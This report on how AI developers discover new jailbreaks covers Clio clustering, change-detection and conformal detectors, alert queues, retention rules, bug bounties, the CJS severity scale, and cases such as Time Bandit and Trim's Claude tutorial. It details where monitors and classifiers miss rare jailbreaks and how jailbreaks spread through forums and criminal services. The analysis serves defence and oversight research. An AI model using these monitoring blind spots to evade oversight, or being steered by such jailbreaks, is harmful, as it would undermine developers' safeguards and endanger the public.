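Clio first has a language model summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and uses a standard algorithm to group them into clusters. A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description. Because there may be thousands of clusters, Clio sorts them into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map and colour by size, growth or safety score. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5%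 for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so 10 million would have cost about $4,900.

An analyst using Clio doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together and removed them. A jailbreak that several people have copied produces the same kind of shared structure. But if their requests are about unrelated subjects, grouping conversations by task will separate them, and the analyst would have to group them by how users framed the request instead.

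Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. They had a Claude model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high ratings and few flags pointed to concerning conversations that the classifiers may have missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An unflagged conversation is not always a successful jailbreak, because the model may have refused. The comparison also assumes that the ratings are accurate, but a jailbreak that evades the classifiers could also evade the rating model.

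Clio is poorly suited to finding rare events. The ordinary version discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio's summaries can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off. The version for safety investigations keeps small clusters and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts, but staff can still miss a small group of jailbreaks inside a large cluster. If Clio sorted 10 million conversations into 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 2,000, and a few dozen jailbreaks might go unnoticed in a cluster about chemistry homework. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

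Hierarchical summarization serves a similar purpose. A language model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so an analyst can review a lot of activity quickly. This can reveal an aim that isn't clear from any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits the method, together with Clio and classifiers, with helping the company find and ban several groups, including one that ran more than 100 political bot accounts on social media. The report describes this investigative work as a safety net for harms that the company's standard detection misses.

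### Watching for changes in the stream

Statistical change detection looks for a shift in traffic as a whole. The developer records what classifier scores normally look like and compares recent scores with that record. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to make this comparison. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of old scores and the share of recent scores at or below it, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. With a window of the latest 100 prompts, the test detected 86.8% of the changes in Leong's experiments, on average about 40 prompts after they began.

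These changes were large because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A new jailbreak accounts for a tiny share of traffic. If it were used in 100 conversations out of 10 million a day, it could move the curve by at most 0.00001. Chance variation in a sample of *n* conversations moves the curve by roughly 1/√*n*, so the test would need about 10 billion conversations, or nearly three years of traffic, to detect the jailbreak. By then the ordinary traffic would have changed far more for other reasons. Even in Leong's tests, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when the harmless traffic was more varied, unless the alarm was recalibrated on that traffic.

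Change detection is therefore more likely to work on a smaller stream, such as the prompts that other detectors have already marked as attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this setting. It tests whether any known attack method could plausibly have produced the latest prompts. If none could, the prompts may come from a new one.

For each prompt, the system takes the numerical state that the model computes while reading it and measures how far this lies from the typical state for a known attack method. It then compares that distance with the distances of reference prompts made with the same method:

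*p* = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as far away) / (1 + number of reference prompts)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. With 99 reference prompts, a new prompt farther out than about half of them gets a *p* of about 0.5, and one farther out than all of them gets 0.01. The system converts each *p* into a score, −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for the first prompt and 4.6 for the second. Because one low *p* could be chance, the system averages the scores over the last ten prompts. It does this separately for every known method and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If even this average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the system raises an alarm. Qian and colleagues call the detector Persist-3.

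A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection. Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm, which falls exponentially with the square of the distance between the threshold and the average score of a known method. But raising the threshold also shrinks the margin by which a new method can exceed it, and the window needed for a given guarantee of detection grows with the inverse square of that margin. If the margin halves, the system needs four times as many prompts in its average, and people keep using the jailbreak while those prompts arrive.

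In the main experiment, each stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched from a known method to an unseen one halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches. A detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, rather than only the latest few prompts, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. A less cautious version of the cumulative detector detected 72.0% but raised eight false alarms. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

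Persist-3 missed more than half of the new methods even after 500 prompts, in streams that contained only attacks. A developer would first have to separate the attacks from ordinary traffic, and a jailbreak that its other detectors missed would never enter the stream. Real attackers also use several methods at once. The experiments covered eleven published methods and four fairly small open models, so they show that the approach can work but not how long it would take on a commercial service.

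### Why human review becomes the delay

Jailbreaks are so rare in ordinary traffic that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Take an invented service with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which use a new jailbreak. Its offline detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations:

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

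The detector produces about 10,090 alerts a day, and only one in 112 is real. This result depends mostly on the false positive rate. At the 1% rate of active monitoring, there would be about 100,000 false alerts a day. Published figures for live classifiers suggest a similar scale. Sharma and colleagues reported a 0.38% refusal rate on production traffic, which would mean 38,000 refusals a day at this volume, and their successor system's 0.05% rate would mean 5,000. A flag from Fable 5's live classifiers is even weaker evidence of misuse, because Anthropic gave the model a wide safety margin.

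If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, reading all 10,090 daily alerts takes 105 people working eight hours a day. A team of 20 can read 1,920 a day, so its backlog grows by 8,170 a day. If the team reads alerts in order of arrival, an alert that arrives after ten days waits about six weeks to be read, all of which counts towards the discovery lag.

In this example, a team that reads alerts in random order reaches a true alert much sooner. It reads 240 alerts an hour, so it opens a true one within about half an hour on average. If the jailbreak occurred only once a day, this would take about six days. The reviewer who opens the alert may still not recognise the jailbreak. Real queues also contain familiar jailbreaks, failed attempts and occasional lapses by the model, and a reviewer who is tired after a hundred alerts may ban the user without asking how the prompt worked.

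Developers can shorten the queue by adding another automated check. Suppose a stronger model examines all 10,090 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and rejects 99% of the false ones. About 81 true and 100 false alerts remain, which two people can read in a day. Clustering would also help by grouping the 81 similar conversations. The gain depends on the stronger model making different mistakes from the detector. If both fail on the same kind of conversation, the true alerts that the stronger model rejects may all belong to the same jailbreak.

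Privacy protections also limit how many people can review conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot by default read the business conversations the company keeps under its new rule for Fable 5. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. With these limits, the developer cannot easily add many more reviewers when alerts pile up.

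### What the developer cannot see

Offline monitoring covers only conversations that the developer stores and is allowed to examine. Many business customers have had zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Live classifiers still check this traffic, but if a jailbreak gets past them, no record remains for an offline monitor to examine. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio covered consumer traffic and part of the traffic from its own API, but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

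Such customers may be trustworthy, but their login credentials can be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials. An attacker who uses them on a zero-retention account gets the same privacy protections as the customer.

Jailbreaks are also harder to find when businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the records may be stored on those companies' systems. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards included offline monitoring on all these services, though with some technical differences between them.

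Anthropic tried to close these gaps with the 30-day retention rule it introduced with Fable 5. The rule applied on every platform, even to customers who otherwise had zero retention. It changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. One of the company's examples was an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. Each variation looks unremarkable if the system deletes it before the next arrives. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, made the model unavailable to customers who had not agreed to share data with Anthropic.

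This reduced customers' privacy. Their prompts may contain patients' records, legal advice or unpublished financial results, and a thief could steal a stored copy or a court could demand it. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester, warned businesses that even agreements they had already negotiated would not exempt them. Regulated companies in particular found it hard to use the models on those terms.

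Even with the requirement in force, Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law obliges it to keep them. The deleted conversations therefore include uses of a new jailbreak that no monitor noticed. If the company learns of the technique in its third month of use, a search of past conversations cannot find the first use, which makes it harder to estimate how long the jailbreak went unnoticed.

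In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was relaxing its data retention requirement after business customers complained. Anthropic's list of models under the policy, *Covered Models*, still gave 30 days as the default in November, including for the newly released Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could temporarily choose zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this option, for instance in response to misuse.

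The planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers store the records in cloud accounts they control. Anthropic's automated systems will analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send alerts directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. This will allow monitoring across many conversations for companies that would otherwise keep no records.

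This arrangement could still delay the discovery of new jailbreaks. A bank's security team that receives an alert will want to know whether an employee misbehaved or someone stole a password. It has less reason to check whether the prompt would also get past the safeguards for other customers, and it cannot compare the conversation with similar ones from those customers. If Anthropic's automated systems do not link these conversations, the company may not learn that the technique works unless the bank reports it.

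## Reports from researchers and bug bounties

A researcher who reports a jailbreak gives the developer the technique and proof that it works. The developer doesn't have to find the right conversation among millions and reconstruct what the user did, so a good report helps it recognize the jailbreak faster. But the developer gets a report only if someone willing to report the jailbreak finds it and can reach the right staff.

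### How a bounty works

Companies often run their bug bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, where researchers read the terms and file reports.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays only for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information about biological threats. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful questions. They also get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version.

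The researcher then has to prove that the technique works, which in the biology bounty means showing the answers it gets to the shared questions. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its separate bounty for ordinary software flaws, but in that policy it asks anyone who finds one to email the company with enough detail for staff to replicate the result.

Staff then triage the reports by sorting them, trying to reproduce them and judging how serious they are. The developer normally recognizes the problem at this stage. Worthless reports slow triage, so staff may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI tools under the software bounty.

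When two people report the same software flaw, Anthropic pays only the first whose report it can fully reproduce. The biology bounty pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, which has much the same effect. Duplicate reports are still useful evidence about how long a jailbreak went unnoticed, because if two researchers independently report the same technique in the same week, others have probably found it too.

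The biology bounty pays up to $35,000 per jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. A researcher whose technique works on half the questions therefore has a reason to improve it before reporting it, although someone else may report it first. After paying, Anthropic still has to build and deploy a fix. The NDA continues to apply, and participants may not disclose even a resolved jailbreak without Anthropic's consent.

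Anthropic selects these participants and gives them the model to attack, so they count as commissioned testers, and their successes do not count as first uses. If an attacker found the same jailbreak earlier, the lag starts at the attacker's first success, but the bounty report does not include that date.

### What the companies offer

Anthropic has raised its top reward from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. The 2024 rewards were for attacks on safeguards Anthropic had not yet deployed, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the 2025 round in similar terms. The current bounty covers deployed systems and accepts reports all year, so it can uncover jailbreaks that are already in use.

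HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats across eight levels of questions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline universal one, and the other two with several separate jailbreaks.

When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 after the June suspension, it opened another HackerOne programme, this one for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

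OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers problems such as hidden text that takes control of an AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The public programme also excludes issues that are easy to find or widely known. That saves money, but a similar rule for jailbreaks would remove the reward for reporting the ones attackers are most likely to have.

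Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the technique, and Google sends no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

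| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope | Who can report | Payment | Publication by the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Those affecting Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once both sides agree the timing |
| OpenAI, private campaigns | Chosen harms, such as biological risks | Accepted applicants | Bounty | NDA covers all findings |
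| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | None | No dedicated programme | None | No programme terms |

Developers publish few response times. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary software flaws within three business days, but it sets no such deadline for jailbreaks reported by email or through the biology bounty. An acknowledgement would only confirm that the report had arrived.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced its round-the-clock team for incoming reports. It also said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It did not say how long confirmation would take.

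### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A team that receives many reports has to decide which to examine first. For this purpose, and so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak in the same terms, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. Reviewers score each technique on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score falls if an expert has to separate the useful outputs from the useless ones.
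- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum of the scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

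Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with other findings that the developer has not yet fixed.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same output would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe before the developer notices it, so a low rating at that point does not prove that the technique was harmless when people first used it.

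The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 has similar components. As Tom's Hardware explains, the draft treats capability gain as the most important component and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

### Why easily found jailbreaks have probably been used

Discoverability matters for the lag because a technique that one outsider found easily is within reach of many others. Suppose *m* other people have been trying to jailbreak the model, and each has a probability *p* of having found the technique by the time the report arrives. If they work independently, the probability that at least one has found it is:

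1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If 5,000 people each independently have a one in a thousand chance of finding a technique, the chance that at least one of them finds it is over 99%. If each person's chance is one in 100,000, it is about 5%. A developer that receives a report of an easy technique should therefore assume it is already in use and search stored conversations for it.

Real attackers read the same forums and start from the same published tricks, so several of them are more likely to arrive at the same technique than if they worked independently. FAR.AI tested this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* by breaking known jailbreaks into components and having software recombine them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the four models, but none on the two strongest. A report about a well-defended model is therefore weaker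 evidence that other attackers have the technique.

Old jailbreak techniques can still work on a new model, so attackers do not always have to search for new ones. The bounty company 0DIN tries its catalogue of known techniques on every new release, and Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, says that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The comparable figures for older models were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells security testing, and Hall does not say how harmful the outputs were, so some of the 11 may have reached only Fable 5's safety margin.

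The CJS scale is an unreliable guide to whether a jailbreak was used before it was reported, because its discoverability score combines how hard the technique is to find with whether the reporter keeps it confidential. A technique gets the highest score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. An easy-to-find technique reported in confidence meets the criteria for both scores. Confidentiality stops the technique from spreading further but doesn't affect whether someone else had already found it.

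### Time Bandit

In November 2024, David Kuszmar, a security researcher, was studying how ChatGPT's GPT-4o model makes decisions when he noticed that it could lose track of the current date. He found that he could use this to get past its safeguards on weapons, nuclear topics and malware. The technique became known as Time Bandit.

*Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, describes how Kuszmar struggled to report the jailbreak. When he contacted OpenAI, it only referred him to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and he considered the material too sensitive to give to a third party. He then approached the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other government bodies, without success. In December BleepingComputer tried to contact OpenAI on his behalf and received no reply. The site referred him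 to CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of software flaws to the companies affected.

CERT/CC succeeded in notifying OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January 2025. According to the notice, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. BleepingComputer tested the jailbreak a day before publishing its article and found that it still worked, although ChatGPT now deleted some of the prompts. OpenAI would not commit to a date for a complete fix.

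Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak 16 to 45 days before CERT/CC's notification, depending on when in November he found it. OpenAI had recognised the jailbreak by 30 January, at most 90 days after the discovery. The account of the failed attempts comes from Kuszmar and BleepingComputer. SC Media and heise online's *ChatGPT* repeat that account, so they are not independent confirmation.

OpenAI may have had a signal much earlier. When CERT/CC tested the technique, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating usage policies and then answered it anyway. An automated check had evidently flagged the request. If OpenAI kept such flags, its records could have contained traces of the jailbreak before Kuszmar wrote to anyone.

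The true lag may also be far longer than 90 days. GPT-4o had been public since May 2024, so someone else could have found the same weakness during the next six months or so and kept quiet. CERT/CC's dates show only how long it took for one well-intentioned finder's report to get attention.

### The jailbreak Pliny said he was withholding

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak that he was withholding. Outsiders cannot test the claim without the technique. Anthropic had rejected his June claim about Fable 5, and that dispute over what counts as a jailbreak is another reason for caution.

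If the claim is true, the discovery lag began no later than Pliny's first success. His announcement would be at most a signal, because it said a jailbreak existed but didn't show how it worked. The lag would end only when the developer obtained the technique or found it independently.

A developer can search the finder's conversations for the technique without the finder's cooperation, if it can identify the accounts used and the conversations are still within the retention period. Someone who used several accounts, or waited a few months before announcing the jailbreak, would be much harder to trace.

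### When a bounty shortens the lag

A simple model shows what a bounty can change. Suppose *n* people would report a jailbreak if they found it and *m* others would use it silently. All of them start together, and a person working alone would need *D* days on average to find it, with the same chance of success every day. The developer has no other way of finding out. If a silent user gets there first, which happens with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), the developer waits another *D*/*n* days on average for one of the reporters to succeed. If *h* is the number of days needed to submit and confirm a report, then:

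average discovery lag = *h* + [*m*/(*m* + *n*)] × *D*/*n*

With 20 reporters, 80 silent users, *D* = 1,000 and *h* = 7, the average lag is 47 days. If a better bounty turns 20 of the silent users into reporters, the lag falls to 22 days. Confirming reports in one day instead of seven saves only six days in either case. For a technique ten times harder to find, the average lag with the original 20 reporters would be more than 400 days.

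Recruiting searchers therefore matters most when a jailbreak is hard to find, but skill matters as well as numbers. In the model, everyone is equally able, whereas a small group of criminals may include a specialist whom no amateur can match. A specialist who works for months on a hard technique also has more to lose by disclosing it.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can sell or publish it instead of reporting it, so rewards for reporting have to compete with those options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Researchers building a reputation also value publicity, which an NDA denies them. Of Anthropic's two programmes, the biology bounty pays well but forbids publication, while the cybersecurity programme allows publication but pays nothing.

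An easy way to reach the developer matters most when the person who found the jailbreak already wants to help. Kuszmar was looking for someone who would listen, so a monitored address and a prompt human reply could have saved weeks, while a larger reward would have saved him little time.

### Objections to bounties

Critics say the scope of most bounties is too narrow. A researcher who finds a jailbreak for a chemical weapon gets nothing from a bounty on biology questions, and a private campaign lasting a month or two is closed for most of the year. A narrow scope concentrates expert reviewers on one of the worst possible harms and keeps trivial reports out of the queue, but a company can limit what it pays for and still accept reports of everything else. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper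 and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Confidentiality terms keep attackers from learning about a jailbreak before it is fixed. That reason weakens after the fix, but the NDAs at both Anthropic and OpenAI continue to apply. They also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose models have the same weakness. If not, the second company may remain unaware of the jailbreak after the first has fixed it.

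Even without an NDA, companies can learn of a shared weakness at different times. For a jailbreak that affected several developers, CERT/CC (2025) notified OpenAI and Mistral AI on 6 March and X on 8 April, 33 days later, before publishing on 25 April. None of the three supplied a statement, but CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's response that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture.

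Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it is fixed, with exceptions for warning governments and other developers. They want an independent clearinghouse to eventually receive reports, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on repair times. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a small step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper has a stake in the matter as a researcher whose report went unanswered, and Gleave has one as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

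Researchers may also face legal risk, because trying to obtain harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage policies. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow the rules of the programme. Anthropic's policy on software flaws contains one, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies, and the policy excludes jailbreaks. It is therefore unclear whether the promise protects someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak. Participants in the biology bounty are better protected, since Anthropic has authorised them to attack the model it gives them.

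Developers also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that a company may prefer not to answer a report, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that any company has left a report unanswered for this reason. Someone who finds a jailbreak and gets no answer, or will not sign an NDA, can still publish it on X, where the developer and attackers can read it at the same time.

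## Public posts and criminal markets

A jailbreak that becomes public may have been used privately for a long time. Someone finds it and uses it alone, then shows it to a few trusted contacts. One of them shares it on a forum or in a large chat channel. Later it appears in a post that anyone can find, and finally somebody builds it into a product. The product's customers type ordinary requests, and a wrapper, software that sits between them and the model, adds the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks skip stages, and many never get beyond the first.

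A developer that watches public sources won't learn of a jailbreak that is used privately or known only to a small group unless someone leaks it. The developer can read a closed forum or chat channel only if someone working for it has joined. It can first see the technique without special access when someone posts it publicly. A jailbreak sold as a product is easy to notice because the seller has to advertise it, but the advertisement may show only that the seller claims to have a jailbreak for a certain model.

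In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the research group Open Measures says that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on the chat service Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. They advertise on X, often with links to Discord.

If the author of a public post had got the technique to work, the date of the post is the latest possible date for first use. The author may have used it for a day or a year before writing about it. When the developer recognises the jailbreak only after the post, this gives a minimum for the lag:

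discovery lag ≥ recognition − first public post

The earliest post an investigator can find may also be a copy of an older one in a closed channel, which would make the true lag even longer.

### Jailbreak sharing in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how jailbreaks spread during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing data sets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags that users had given their own posts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

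Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", or sets of similarly worded prompts. About nine in ten sets were small, with fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small set on two sources over 42 days. The larger sets averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and adapt jailbreaks that work, while those that do not catch on soon disappear.

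Some obscure jailbreaks worked as well as the popular ones, however. Of 129 prompts from the smaller sets, 16 got answers to more than 95% of prohibited questions. Half of those 16 came from Discord.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One set that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer that watched only Reddit would not have seen it until then. The researchers found Discord users asking each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The study probably understates such delays, because the researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory and could not see truly private groups.

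Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models that year. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though OpenAI may have learned of it sooner. The researchers' main tests don't establish whether the prompt worked for all of that time, because they used fixed versions of the models from March 2023.

The researchers also tested later versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the 11 largest sets succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version still refused when the researchers combined the blocked prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. OpenAI had therefore probably recognised the popular jailbreaks by early November, but it may have known about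 them for most of the year. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time OpenAI took to notice the jailbreaks and how much it took to block them.

### Closed groups and paid services

Several of the places where people shared jailbreaks openly in 2023 have since closed or gone quiet. JailbreakChat, the website that supplied most of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data set, stopped updating after May 2023. Reddit banned the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025, when it had over 229,000 users, up from about 13,500 members at the time of Shen and colleagues' study. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), X was changing its rules at the same time to make jailbreaking punishable. Pliny still announced his Fable 5 claim on X six months later.

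These closures make jailbreaks harder for beginners to find, but developers also lose sources that anyone could read. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the security company Bitsight found that jailbreak activity had continued elsewhere, on forums, in Telegram channels, in direct messages and on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users were also moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures that they tried on several models.

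Some people sell jailbreaks as text. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports a forum user's claim that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. It also reports that on 8 June 2026 someone on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. ZeroFox did not confirm that any of these jailbreaks worked, and a seller could easily be lying.

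Some sellers offer access to a model that is already jailbroken. Kriminal.ai is a subscription chatbot advertised to criminals on the open web, with public prices. In August 2026, the firm ThreatDown found that the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, SpaceXAI's model, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Other criminal chatbots may involve no jailbreak at all. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, earlier products such as WormGPT relied on jailbreaks of existing models, but the creator of Xanthorox claims to run his own models on his own servers. If his claim is true, the companies that run hosted models have no safeguard to repair in response to Xanthorox.

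Some services also resell ordinary access to models, which makes it harder to trace who used a jailbreak. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that resold Claude at 5–15% of the official price and had 881 registered users. The service routed their requests through a pool of accounts funded with free promotional credits. If Anthropic bans one of these accounts, the customer can continue through another. The operator can also read every prompt, so a customer who types in a private jailbreak may be revealing it to the operator.

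### The dates in the Trim case

A Russian-speaking cybercriminal who calls himself Trim turned a set of Claude jailbreaks from a forum tutorial into a product in about three months. Maor (2026) describes the case in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, a report for the security company Cato Networks. In March 2026 Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum on six ways to get past Claude Opus's safeguards. On 21 June he returned with an automated tool that scans websites for weaknesses. Cato published its report on 21 July, and the press covered it the same day.

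Infosecurity Magazine dates the tutorial to 31 March, but Maor's report dates it to 13 March. One of them may have swapped the digits. Maor also writes that the product followed "nearly three months later", which fits 31 March better, since the product appeared on 21 June, 82 days after that date and 100 days after 13 March. Forum members had been able to read the tutorial for 112 days before Cato described it publicly, or for 130 days if the earlier date is right.

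The methods were probably in use before either date. Trim wrote in the tutorial that his income depended on them, so if he was telling the truth, he had already been using them. Another forum user replied that they worked. Maor does not say whether Cato tested them.

Neither Maor nor Infosecurity Magazine says whether anyone notified Anthropic or whether the company replied. Anthropic may have found the methods in its own traffic before Trim wrote about them, read the tutorial in March, or learned of it from the news in July. The lag could have been a few days in the first case, and in the last it was at least 112 days plus however long Trim had used the methods privately. Because the date Anthropic noticed is unknown, the 112 days between the two publications are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the lag.

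If Anthropic did learn of the methods on 21 July and had kept 30 days of conversations, its search of them would have reached back only to 21 June, the day Trim announced the product. The search would have missed everything he and his readers had done with the tutorial before then.

The tutorial and the product may also have used different jailbreaks. The product ran on Opus 4.8, with instructions that Trim said he had adapted from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so those instructions were at most 12 days old when he announced the product. If Anthropic had blocked some of the March methods by then, Trim may have replaced them with newer ones, which would have their own dates of first use.

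### How developers can monitor public sources

A developer can collect attackers' public posts, pick out those about its own models, and try the techniques. Shen and colleagues built JailbreakHub, their collection and testing software, partly so that developers could do this. They planned to update its data twice a year, which would be much too slow for rapid response, but a developer could run the same steps every day.

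A post can alert the developer only after the developer's staff or software collects it, and there are many posts to collect and test. The security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels for *Threat Zone 2026*. Bitsight found that much of the early material was unverified and often did not work.

False alarms are nevertheless easier to handle here than in production traffic. When a post contains the whole technique, the developer can test it automatically against the current model, without an analyst reviewing each post. The developer can't do this with an advertisement that keeps the jailbreak secret.

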